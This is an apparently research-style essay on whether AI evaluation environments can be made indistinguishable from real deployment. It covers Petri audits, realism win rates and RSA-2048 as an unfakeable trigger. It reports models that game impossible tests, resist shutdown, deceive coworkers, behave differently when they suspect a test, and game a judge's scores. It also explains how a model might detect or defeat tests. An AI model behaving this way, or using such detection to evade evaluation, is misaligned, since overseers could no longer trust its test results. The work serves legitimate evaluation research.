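If a tester makes up each fact separately and then compares it with all the others, the work grows with the square of the number of facts. The faking-burden argument is based on the number of pairs that might conflict, but a generator that derives its answers from one underlying state doesn't need to make those comparisons.

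An invented map with 1,000 towns has 499,500 distances between pairs of towns. These distances have to be consistent, since the direct distance between two towns can't be longer than the route through a third, and there are 166,167,000 groups of three towns that could break this rule. If the tester invented each distance separately, some would almost certainly conflict. The generator can avoid this by giving each town a position. It then stores 2,000 coordinates and calculates any distance when the model looks it up, and the distances are consistent because they all come from the same positions.

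A simple record can also replace many comparisons. If 1,000 employees need different ID numbers, the generator can keep a list of the numbers it has used and look up each new one in it. That takes 1,000 lookups instead of comparing all 499,500 pairs. Bellare and Rogaway use such a list to fill in a random table in which no answer may appear twice.

Counting pairs can also make the work look easier than it is. In the fraud case, the answer that Carla received no copy conflicts with the three earlier statements only when all four are taken together, so a tester who compared only pairs of statements would miss the conflict.

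Two things measure the tester's work better than the number of pairs: how much of the world the tester can derive from a compact state, and how hard it is to find a state that satisfies all the conditions. For an invented firm, a ledger, a staff list and a calendar would settle most questions about balances, job titles and meeting dates, but not everything people write in their emails. If an email mentions that a colleague has broken an ankle, the tester has to add this to the state record, and later emails can't say that the colleague went skiing the following week. Checking details like these takes real work, and a test with a lot of free-form writing will have many of them.

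### Is faking harder than detecting?

*Open Problems*, a page on Kovařík and Gavenčiak's project website, describes their attempts to formalize their conjecture that faking is harder than detecting.

Some existing results rule out the most general version of the claim. In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved a theorem about rules that assign a yes-or-no answer to every question. For any such rule and any limit on the detectors' size, measured in logic gates, there is a simulator that fools all of those detectors to within a chosen margin of error. However complicated the rule is, the simulator's size is at most a constant times the detectors' size limit divided by the square of the margin.

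The simulator in that theorem can be larger than the detectors it fools. Two arguments in the 2009 paper and one in a later paper suggested that this was unavoidable. In *Supersimulators* (2025), Dwork and Tankala got around those arguments by letting the size limit depend on the rule. They prove that for every rule there is some size *s* such that a simulator of size *s* fools all detectors up to size *s*¹⁰⁰, with a margin of error of one tenth.

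This theorem doesn't help anyone build a test, because it shows only that such a simulator exists, and its upper limit on the simulator's size is the length of the question raised to the power 10³⁰⁰. The detector also sees only one random question and its answer, whereas a model in a test can ask many questions of its own choosing. But the theorem shows that a simulator can fool detectors far larger than itself. The pair of strings with the same hash is an example of the opposite, since a fake there is trivial to detect and a convincing one is infeasible to produce. Any true version of the conjecture therefore has to specify which kinds of world it applies to.

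*Open Problems* lists the lack of a good measure of complexity as one of three obstacles to a proof. Kovařík and Gavenčiak want to use minimum entanglement as the measure, meaning the least information about its environment that a model needs to do a task. They tried to define it by how much the solution to the task reveals about the state of the environment, and how much the state reveals about the solution. Some versions counted trivial connections, while others depended too much on one mathematical framework.

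They also have to decide what makes a test indistinguishable from reality. The AI might ask one question or many, adapting each to earlier answers, and its computing power might be limited or unlimited. These choices affect what anyone can prove. A lazily sampled table withstands any number of questions from an observer with unlimited computing power, while Dwork and Tankala's simulator only has to withstand a single random question from an observer with limited power. The margin of error matters too. Hu and colleagues note that if it is proportional to the number of possible edges, a graph with no edges can pass for one with relatively few.

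Even with both definitions in place, the proof would remain, and its main difficulty is planting. A clique is a group of vertices that are all connected to each other. If someone plants a very large clique in a random graph, its members are easy to find because they have noticeably more edges than the other vertices, but researchers generally believe that no efficient algorithm can find a small enough one. Kovařík and Gavenčiak don't know whether real-world facts are easy or hard to plant in this sense, given that dates have to match the news and the news has to match the markets. Ideally, they would prove that the cost of a convincing test grows faster than any fixed power of a task's minimum entanglement.

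## How well do test worlds made on demand hold up today?

No known rule generates ten years of consistent company email, so testers have a second language model write it. One widely used program for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. The model under test is called the target, and a second model, called the auditor, plays the user and makes up what the target sees.

### One Petri audit

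A researcher starts an audit with a seed instruction, a few sentences describing the situation to set up and the behaviour to look for. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used seeds like this one: give the target a job as a coding assistant, a plotting library with a bug, and a failing test that includes a condition no code could meet. The user asks the target to fix the code and leave the tests alone. The researchers want to know whether the target will cheat by changing the test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The audit then runs like this:

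1. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company would normally supply.
2. It invents tools, such as one for opening files and one for running commands. Each tool is only a name and a description, with no working program behind it.
3. It writes the user's first message.
4. When the target asks to open a file, the auditor makes up the contents and returns them as if they came from a disk.
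5. If the target edits the file and runs the tests, the auditor has to work out what the edited code would have printed, and write that.
6. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. Each continuation is a branch.
7. At the end, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

This is much like the generation on demand that the reply describes. The plotting library may seem to have hundreds of files, but the auditor writes only the ones that the target opens. The conversation so far serves as the state record. Rolling back is a form of rewinding, although the auditor mostly uses it to try a different line of attack rather than to hide a mistake.

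Petri greatly reduced the work such tests take. A researcher can try out an idea with a few minutes of effort, instead of first writing the scene's emails, documents and tools by hand. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models.

### How convincing are the audits?

Researchers can count how often a target says it suspects a test, but this misses any suspicion the target doesn't express. They can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. When Kissane and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes confidently rated transcripts of real use as tests.

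They therefore preferred to measure the realism win rate. A judge model receives two transcripts, is told that one comes from a test and the other from a real user, and picks the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. A judge that guessed at random would produce a rate of 50%.

The main experiment used five seeds, each with an impossible test in a different kind of software. The auditor ran ten audits per seed, with at most 60 turns each. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, and only the judge used extended reasoning. The judge compared the final branch of each audit with 25 real transcripts of the first author's work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. With 50 audits, that made 1,250 pairs for each version of Petri.

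With standard Petri, the average realism win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor an indexed folder of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. A folder without the codebases still improved the rate substantially. Some of the material closely matched the seeds, such as a real bug from a plotting library, but less relevant material worked almost as well.

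For one seed, the researchers also had a model sort the reasons the judge gave when it correctly identified the test. With real materials, the judge cited an overly clean transcript much less often, and unnatural users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the richer projects were harder for the auditor to keep track of. That increase is a small example of the effect predicted in the faking-burden argument, in which added detail creates new chances for contradiction, but the improvements far outweighed it.

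Making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Perhaps its suspicions don't affect how often it cheats. Kissane and colleagues mention another possibility, that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99% sure whether it is in a test, in which case neither version of the audit would have made a difference. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

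The right target can differ from 50%, because some real transcripts look more real than others. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a different judge and compared real coding sessions with other real sessions. The sessions they wanted to match won only 43% of the time. Petri audits with an invented setting won 29% of the time, and audits that continued a real session won 42%.

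### What later repairs fix

The auditor can spoil a scene with a single implausible message. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each message before it reaches the target and has the auditor rewrite any that are too unlikely. It flags users who behave strangely, tools that contradict themselves and overly obvious temptations. Anthropic also rewrote many seeds to supply names, places and background, so the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone.

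As a side effect, the opportunities for misbehaviour came later and among more routine material, and some targets missed them. A test can therefore become more realistic by no longer presenting the target with the intended opportunity to misbehave.

Another flaw is that an auditor's imitation of a coding agent's scaffold may differ from the real one. The scaffold is the program that gives the model its system prompt, tools and automatic reminders. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the target inside the real scaffold of Claude Code or of the equivalent products from OpenAI and Google. The auditor still writes the user's messages and makes up most tool results. It can also rewrite the background information that the scaffold inserts to fit the invented project.

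Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested Dish together with critique refinement, which tries to improve every message the auditor sends. The auditor drafts a message, and a separate copy of the target criticises it and explains how to make it look more like real use. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more realistic of the two versions. In the most thorough setting, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, and a knockout then picks one of the four results.

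The judge in these experiments was also a copy of the target. The table gives the realism win rates with and without each method. The last two columns cover only coding scenarios.

| Target | Standard Petri | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding | With Dish, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
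| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped with every target, and combining them in the coding scenarios worked better than using either alone. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the test in at least 93% of pairs in every column. Sonnet 4.6 was always the auditor, so when Opus 4.8 was the target, a weaker model was faking what it observed. Kissane and colleagues found that stronger auditors make more realistic audits.

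Another fix is to write part of the scene in advance. An improvising auditor has to invent a workplace while deciding how to test the target, and it may invent a different workplace on every run. A written plan can specify the files, the tools and the user's role, leaving the auditor to fill in the rest. This applies the planting method from the previous section to an office. It makes contradictions less likely and repeated runs easier to compare, but the tester has to foresee which facts will matter.

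### A consistent scene can still look staged

Kissane and colleagues also tried a more dramatic scenario, in which the target receives alerts that it is about to be shut down and could prevent it. The target was Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that often resisted shutdown in earlier tests. For comparison, they used 30 real transcripts, ten from Claude Code and twenty from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Ten of the WildChat conversations involved harmful requests or misuse, and ten involved users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

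The realism win rate was near 0% even with the folder of real materials. Rewriting the seed to make the story more detailed and believable raised the rate to 15.0% without those materials, and adding them brought it to only 19.3%. The main problem was therefore the story, not the files or tools.

A slice is consistent if its parts don't contradict each other, and plausible if a model would be reasonably likely to encounter it in real use. A shutdown scene can be consistent but implausible, because a model has learned from its training data that companies rarely send a model a shutdown notice along with the means to prevent the shutdown, while safety researchers do this quite often.

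The odds formula from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 real episodes for every test, and a shutdown scene of this kind appears in one test in 100 but only one real episode in a million. The scene is then 10,000 times as likely in a test, so seeing it moves the odds from 1,000 to 1 in favour of real use to 10 to 1 in favour of a test. Checking new details against a state record can't help, because the model can suspect a test without finding any contradiction.

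Petri 2.0 similarly distinguishes between cues from the task and cues from the environment. The classifier is supposed to remove only the environmental cues. If it removed the unusual authority or the conflicting goals that a seed depends on, the audit would no longer test what it was designed to test.

Testers can make some scenes more plausible by surrounding them with routine work. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models as robot controllers in kitchens and laboratories where following an ordinary instruction would cause harm, for example by mixing bleach with acid. In early versions, models often suspected a test when they met the hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before it.

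Ahlqvist and colleagues found that critique refinement also made audits longer, more gradual and less blatant, but less faithful to their seeds. Fidelity fell most when GPT-5.5 gave the feedback, because only about 9% of its critiques took the purpose of the test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Realism still improved when the researchers counted only the seeds that the audits followed closely.

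These changes affected the test results. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the standard audits, but in the realistic ones it went along with some of the same kinds of harm when they were part of routine work for a believable employer. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits, partly because they left out the blunt situations in which it had taken drastic action. An implausible test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

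Plausibility also complicates the idea that a model can judge whether a scene is real by how much it would cost to fake. The shutdown scene costs very little to write, and it would look staged however much a tester spent on its files. An ordinary day of bug fixing is easy to believe, but it gives the model fewer chances to do serious harm.

### How often do models suspect a test?

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company on the messaging service Slack, where AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. The researchers wrote the message history and calendars in advance. During each run, five copies of the same model write to each other, so most of the new material comes from the models being tested. In 70 runs with seven models, 90 of the 350 agents (26%) wrote in their reasoning that the situation, the people or the data were artificial.

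One DeepSeek model suspected a test in 74% of cases, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 2%. Many of the suspicious agents attributed an odd detail to whoever wrote the scenario. Another 11% noticed only how the simulation ran, for example that its clock moved forward with each tool call.

Suspicion had little visible effect on whether agents deceived their colleagues. Among agents acting for the two employees under pressure to hide something, 83% of those that voiced suspicion made false or misleading statements, compared with 74% of the others. Most of this gap arose because the two DeepSeek models were more suspicious and more deceptive than average. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

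Alt found signs that suspecting a test may affect how models act. Each of the three models with public weights acted unsafely less often when it suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 24% of episodes with suspicion and 39% without. Among models with visible reasoning, suspicion appeared in 19% of hazardous single question-and-answer episodes, but in only 6% of those in which the model controlled a robot step by step. The models rarely mentioned that the robot's surroundings were simulated, even though the pictures were not photorealistic. In this case, a longer episode with more to observe did not make the models more suspicious, at least in what they wrote.

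These percentages are probably too low because they include only suspicion that a model puts into words. The realism win rate, as Ahlqvist and colleagues point out, probably understates how realistic the tests are, because the judge knows that one of the two transcripts is a test. A target in the middle of a task has no real transcript to compare with its own.

Models also mistake real use for a test. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts, it usually ranked the harmful conversations as the least realistic. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. When Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller Claude model were given real harmful requests to answer, they said about 1% of the time that they suspected a test.

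In a more serious case in 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute acted on the real internet. Taraz and colleagues write that the agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that the people they were dealing with were real.

Such mistakes make testing a little easier, because a model that has learned how strange real use can be has less reason to treat every oddity as proof of a test. But they are not reassuring, because although the cautious model that Kovařík and Gavenčiak imagine would behave well if it mistook real use for a test, the agents in the British incident continued their attack.

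### How accurate are made-up tool results?

An auditor that makes up tool results is predicting how a computer, a website or an app would respond. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained models specifically for this and compared them with general-purpose models. Their benchmark has 2,170 predictions in seven kinds of environment, including command lines, software projects, web searches and phone apps. The team first recorded how the real environments responded to AI agents. They then gave each model the history up to a certain point and the agent's next action, and asked it to predict the response.

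A judge model compared each prediction with the real response and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger of the two Qwen-AgentWorld models was the best simulator, averaging 58.71 out of 100. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.59. The best score was 70.10 for calls to software tools and 68.49 for programming tasks, but only 37.82 for web searches.

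These scores are average ratings, so 58.71 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers would give a test away. The benchmark is also stricter than a tester needs to be in one respect. A simulator loses points if its search results contradict the real ones, but an invented company's files have no real version to match. All three judge models rated the simulators highest on format and consistency and lowest on factual accuracy. Format and consistency matter more than factual accuracy in an invented world, but a test that refers to real companies or news needs accurate facts too.

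In another respect the benchmark is easier than an audit, because each prediction starts from a real history, while an auditor builds on its own earlier inventions, including any mistakes. The scores cover the first, middle and last turns of recorded episodes, but they don't measure how errors accumulate when one simulator produces a whole episode.

Training can improve a simulator. It raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 47.73 to 56.39, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.6's. But training for a judge's ratings can introduce flaws. At one stage, the Qwen simulator learned to praise its own work in its output, for example by remarking that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The researchers had to change the scoring to stop this. Critique refinement could introduce similar flaws, since it also selects whatever its judge rates best.

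### Small error rates in long episodes

Even a simulator that rarely makes mistakes will make some in a long episode. Suppose each response has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the target can see, and that the flaws are independent. The chance that *n* responses contain no flaw is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 61% for 50 responses and 0.7% for 500. To produce 500 responses without a flaw 95% of the time, the simulator would need an error rate of about one in 10,000.

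The target may need to see more than one flaw before it concludes that it is in a test. If it needs three, a test with 50 responses will go undetected 99% of the time, but one with 500 will go undetected only 12% of the time, because it should contain about five flaws. Tolerance for occasional flaws therefore helps much more in a short test than in a long one.

The assumption of a constant error rate may be too optimistic, since later responses have more earlier ones to contradict. If every pair of responses has a one in 10,000 chance of conflicting, then fifty responses, which make 1,225 pairs, have an 88% chance of all agreeing. For five hundred responses, which make 124,750 pairs, the chance is about four in a million. A generator that derives every response from one underlying state can avoid this growing risk, but an auditor that improvises each answer from the transcript has less protection.

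### The price of text and the price of coherence

Generating the text is cheap. Language model providers charge by the token, a short word or a piece of a longer one, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Suppose a simulator costs $10 per million tokens written and $2 per million read. Writing enough text to fill a million-token context window would then cost $10.

Keeping the text consistent costs more than writing it. If the simulator fills the window with 500 responses and rereads all the earlier text before each one, it reads an average of half a million tokens per response, or 250 million in total. At the assumed price, this costs $500, fifty times as much as the writing.

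Checking and revising every response multiplies the cost again. In the most thorough form of critique refinement, each message takes about 31 model calls: 4 first drafts, 8 critiques, 8 revisions and 11 comparisons. If the model rereads the whole record on every call, the total comes to about $15,500. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read the record once, and would probably miss a date that conflicts with another a thousand pages later.

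A company about to release a major model could afford all of this, but the money may not buy enough realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that realism improved as they used more computation, but their most thorough setting still left Opus 4.8 at 7%. So far, price has been less of an obstacle than the lack of a method that works well on the strongest models.

### Would testers have to rewind too often?

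The reply to the faking-burden argument allows for mistakes, because the tester can rewind after the model notices one. Kovařík answered in the comments under his and Gavenčiak's post that the tester "would roll back a lot." He expects that in a complex situation, a capable model would keep noticing flaws. Some would conflict with much earlier events, so the tester would have to rewind well past the last step. Sometimes the model would become suspicious and the tester wouldn't know why.

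Kovařík suggests that the tester would eventually find it cheaper to build one part of the world properly, then another, and then the connections between them, until much of the environment existed. He accepts that not every task would lead to this, but conjectures that the most important ones would.

The number of responses a tester would have to generate depends heavily on how soon each flaw is found. The next table shows the average number needed to get an episode of 500 responses without a flaw, assuming that flaws are independent and that a new response is as likely to be flawed as the one it replaces.

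| When the flaw comes to light | 1% of responses flawed | 10% of responses flawed |
|---|---|---|
| At once, so the tester redoes one response | 505 | 556 |
| At the end, and the tester can find the flawed response and redo everything after it | about 1,800 | about 14,400 |
| At the end, and the tester can't find it and starts again | about 76,000 | too many to be possible |

Frequent rewinding therefore adds little work by itself. Even if one response in ten is flawed, the tester does only 11% more work as long as each flaw shows immediately. Kovařík's other two points matter much more. Flaws found late multiply the work, and flaws the tester can't locate can make it impossible.

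Kissane and colleagues tried something close to this. They told an auditor to watch for any sign that the target suspected a test, roll back to before it appeared, rewrite the message and continue. They ran three audits on each of about 111 seeds. They abandoned the approach, although the target voiced less suspicion in the final branches. That reduction is hard to interpret because discarding the branches with voiced suspicion guarantees some of it.

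Ahlqvist and colleagues compared critique refinement with using about the same amount of computation on extra branches. They let the auditor roll back freely and gave it 235 turns instead of 30. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a realism win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same seeds. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, even the best branch was not clearly better than an ordinary audit. The comparison doesn't directly test rewinding as a repair, since the auditor could use the branches to explore new approaches, and the selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary audits. Still, it suggests that improving a message before the target sees it is a better use of computation than making more attempts.

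Testers have also begun to build parts of the world, as Kovařík predicted. They now give auditors real codebases and run target models inside real scaffolds. But these parts took little work to build, because the materials already existed, a tester can use the same folder for many audits, and nobody had to connect the parts into a whole company. For coding tests of a few dozen turns, the evidence favours combining real materials prepared in advance with details made up on demand, and occasionally rewinding to fix mistakes.

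Kovařík was writing about much longer and more complex scenarios, such as an apparent opportunity to take over. Over hundreds of responses, more flaws would become apparent late, and the tester's situation would get closer to the one in the bottom row of the table.

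## What happens when the model can compute and act?

A model can often check the result of a program it runs, but it usually can't work out what an invented email should have said. Bostrom's exception for computers reflects this difference. His simulator can't simply make up a computer's workings on demand, and the same applies to any system that people build to turn unobserved events into results they can verify independently. For example, someone who divides one large number by another on a laptop doesn't watch its circuits, but can check the answer by multiplying back. The simulator may therefore have to represent every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements.

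Bostrom doesn't consider this a serious problem, because present-day computers have negligible power compared with those of the civilisation he imagines. He adds that if people keep building more and faster machines, simulating the machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating the brains. An AI tester doesn't have that much computing power to spare, because the computers in the test world may be meant to be as powerful as the tester's own.

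### A short answer to a long calculation

*Astronomy, Space Exploration and the Great Filter* gives a formula in which the work of simulating a world depends on the number of observers *M*, their complexity *C* and the time *T*, but not on the size of the world. Another participant in that discussion constructed a world where the formula gives an implausible result. The construction uses an NP problem, whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find.

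1. Take an NP problem with *n* yes-or-no choices, which has 2ⁿ possible solutions.
2. Imagine a universe with 2ⁿ computers. Each checks one possible solution, which takes *n*ᵖ steps for some fixed power *p*.
3. A computer that finds a correct solution sends it to the only observer, who checks it again in another *n*ᵖ steps.
4. There is one observer, of complexity *n*ᵖ, and the whole process lasts 2*n*ᵖ steps. According to the formula, simulating it takes about 2*n*²ᵖ steps.
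5. The observer checks the solution, so the simulator has to provide a correct one. It has then solved the problem in a number of steps that grows only as a power of *n*. The same method would work for every NP problem, so P would equal NP.

If *n* is 100 and *p* is 2, this universe contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ computers, which together perform about 1.3 × 10³⁴ steps. The formula allows the simulator only 200 million steps. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, the formula can't hold for every world.

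The commenter who proposed the formula replied that it covers approximations, not exact copies of every possible machine. There may be no fast way to approximate computers and brains, so working out what one person observes could require simulating the recent history of other people and computers. The commenter thought this made little difference in 2015, because the world's computers together did not do vastly more computation than its brains.

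The commenter also suggested that a simulator could alter the observer's mind. Suppose someone in 2100 solves a very hard problem on a powerful computer, checks the answer, and concludes that no weaker computer could be running the world. The simulator could make this person believe they had instead chosen a problem whose answer it had already stored.

Approximation helps a tester with emails and conversations, where many versions would be equally convincing, but not with a program's output, which is either right or wrong. The tester can also alter the model itself, but only in a limited way. If the model has written down the problem it wants to solve, the tester can replace that text with a problem whose answer they already have, and the model will read the replacement as its own choice. The swap may fail if the model took the problem from its training data or derived it from something else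 in the episode. Like other edits to a model's reasoning, it also makes the results harder to interpret.

It is often simpler for the tester to let the calculation fail. The model can check a solution, but it can't easily check a report that the program ran out of time. Real programs run out of time and memory too, so a failure is suspicious only if the model has reason to expect more computing power than the tester can provide.

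### A real computer in an invented office

A tester can give the model a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs real programs, instead of having an auditor predict what a program would print. The sandbox produces correct results, including error messages that nobody planned, and costs no more than any other computer of its size. Ordinary computation is therefore not a problem for the reply's argument. For example, the tester can invent a company's accounts and let a real spreadsheet program add them up.

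But a code tool lets the model examine far more of the invented world. In the fraud example from the first section, the testers write only the 60 emails that the model opens. If the model writes a short program to search the whole archive for the ten largest payments, it sees only ten lines, but those lines depend on all 40,000 emails because the program has to read every one.

The testers must then write the whole archive, decide in advance what such searches will find, or intercept the program and make up its output. At $10 per million tokens, the price assumed in the previous section, 40,000 emails of 250 tokens each would cost only $100 to write. Keeping them consistent would cost much more, and the model's program could compare every date within seconds. The observation budget must therefore include what the model's programs can read as well as what the model itself reads. This matters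 less in coding tests, because testers can supply a complete real codebase.

### The factors of RSA-2048

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave the two prime factors of RSA-2048 as an example of an observation that a tester can't produce. His example concerns adversarial training, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the first one behave unacceptably, and the developers train the first model to behave better on them. If the search found every such input, the trained model would behave acceptably on all inputs. But if the model behaves well until its input contains those factors, the search can't produce the input that would reveal the problem.

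RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on large numbers being hard to factor. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a series of public challenges. The company RSA Security published its first list of these numbers, each the product of secret primes, in 1991, according to Scientific American. A computer can multiply two candidate factors and compare the result with RSA-2048 in a fraction of a second. But a tester would have to find the factors to set off the bad behaviour in a test. If each factor has 1,024 bits, a random guess would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁷ tries.

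Planting the solution doesn't help here, because a model that learned the digits of RSA-2048 in training would detect that the tester had substituted a product of two known primes.

The public factoring record is 896 bits, far below 2,048. Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number on 3 September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with the help of Claude, and he lists its two factors in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still considers RSA-2048 out of reach for conventional computers. The 896-bit calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (a GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once), according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*. Claude helped adapt existing software to these chips, but the factoring method did not become significantly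 faster.

These records make it possible to estimate the price of the missing factors. Lu's calculation cost about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Cook's *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, and each additional bit doubles the work of breaking it. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026) explains that the US standards agency NIST rates a 2,048-bit key at about 112 bits. The 38-bit difference multiplies the work by 2³⁸, or about 275 billion. At Lu's cost, factoring RSA-2048 would take about $10¹⁷, roughly a thousand times what the world economy produces in a year. The ratings are approximate, but no tester could pay even a thousandth of that amount.

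An observation can therefore be impossible to fake even if it is only a few hundred digits long, so the difficulty of faking depends on more than how much the model observes. The practical danger is smaller than this difficulty suggests. By 5 December 2026, nobody had announced a way to break RSA-2048, so a model that waited for the factors before misbehaving would also behave well in real use until someone published them. That may happen eventually, because a large enough quantum computer could find them. As 路老闆 reports, Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that this would take fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits and less than a week, but no such machine exists yet. Developers could use the published factors in a test immediately, though copies of the model already in use might see them on the same day.

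The model also can't rule out that its developers already have the factors. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened some encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that the discoveries did not affect RSA. Still, the companies that test the most capable models are making discoveries in cryptography. If one of them secretly found a fast way to factor large numbers, it could show a model the factors in a test.

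Christiano also proposed that the second model only describe the dangerous input, for example as any text containing the factors of RSA-2048, so that it wouldn't have to produce the factors. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops this proposal, which requires an overseer to work out how the model would respond without running it on such a text. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a proof that someone can hide a trigger in a model so well that finding it is infeasible, even with full access to the model. Developers might still be able to detect the trigger when it arrives by examining each new input. These methods could make a model safer, but they work by inspecting it and don't make a test harder to distinguish from real use.

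### Calculations that real work requires

Large calculations that are part of a model's normal work are a more immediate problem than RSA-2048. Suppose a model helps an AI company build its next system and chooses the settings for a training run. If the company says a month later that the run has finished, the model can test how well the resulting system performs.

Lu's calculation cost about $84 per GPU per day. At that price, a month on 10,000 GPUs would cost about $25 million. A tester could present an older model as the result, but only if the company has already trained one with similar enough settings. Otherwise the tester has to pay for the run or end the episode before the run finishes. An AI company could afford to pay for such a run once, but probably not for each of a hundred test episodes.

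### Could a tester falsify a check?

Nate Soares has described how an AI could use a large calculation to defend itself against tampering. An AI that suspected its surroundings were fake could use the computing power it had apparently received to factor a large number. It could then build the factors into much of its later reasoning and many of its actions, so that many things would break if the factors were wrong.

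Every time this AI used the factors, it would be checking them again, so a tester would have to do more than make it believe that false factors were correct. The tester would have to separate the AI's reasoning and actions from the factors, then falsify each check that the AI used to confirm they were still connected, including any new checks it devised. Soares accepts that this is possible in principle, but he argues that developers who understood an AI well enough to do it could use that understanding to build an AI they had no need to deceive. He also imagines an AI that thinks in encrypted form, using a method that allows calculation without decryption. He thinks this would defeat the deception entirely.

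Soares is writing about a superintelligence that knows its developers tamper with its mind. A tester who needs to deceive a present-day model for a few hours has an easier task. The tester can set the episode in a company with one modest computer, whose failure to factor a huge number won't look suspicious.

Errors can also spread during ordinary work, without the model planning it. If an auditor makes up a total in a company's accounts, the model may use it in a budget, a tax estimate and a report to the board. If the total is wrong, it then produces several contradictions. This is another reason to calculate such results on a real computer instead of making them up.

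### When the model changes its surroundings

A model that can act can also check whether the world responds to its actions as it should. In Soares's stock market example, the AI makes a clever trade and may see the response in a short form, such as a day's prices. Those prices depend on a billion trades the AI never sees, much as a short solution to a hard NP problem depends on a vast amount of unseen work.

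Unlike the factors of a number, a market's response to a trade has no single correct value that the AI can check, so the tester only needs to produce a plausible response. This gets harder as the AI gets better at predicting traders. An AI that understood traders much better than the tester did could notice that the simulated traders had missed an opportunity that real ones would have taken.

The example is much less persuasive for present models. A small order hardly affects the price of a widely traded share, so a tester can replay recorded prices from a day after the model's training data ends. The tester could also have other copies of the model, which are equally capable, play traders, as Taraz and colleagues used copies of one model as coworkers in their simulated company. At one cent per decision, a billion decisions would cost $10 million, but a thousand simulated traders might be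 enough to produce believable prices, and one decision from each would cost $10. Recorded prices stop being realistic if the model places orders large enough to move the market. Simulated traders may also become less convincing if they have to react sensibly to the model's strategy for weeks.

Soares also suggests that physical experiments could reveal how much computing power a world contains. Water, for example, flows in ways that take a lot of computation to simulate. Testers of household robots can avoid this problem by using real water in a real kitchen. Alt's robot tests suggest that less realistic surroundings may be enough for present models.

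A model's freedom to act strengthens, in one respect, the case for generating responses on demand. If the model has ten options at each of 20 steps, its actions could lead to 10²⁰ different histories. No tester could prepare responses for all of them, but a tester who waits for each action needs only 20 responses. If something goes wrong inside a sandbox, the tester can rewind the conversation and restore the files from a saved copy, but can't recall a message that has reached a real person.

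### What malware analysts have learned

Computer security researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They run suspicious programs in sandboxes to observe them safely, but many malicious programs check for a sandbox and behave harmlessly if they find one. *Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) compares these programs with AI agents under test. It says that the basic methods of evasion have changed little, but attackers and defenders have kept refining their techniques, and neither side has gained a lasting advantage.

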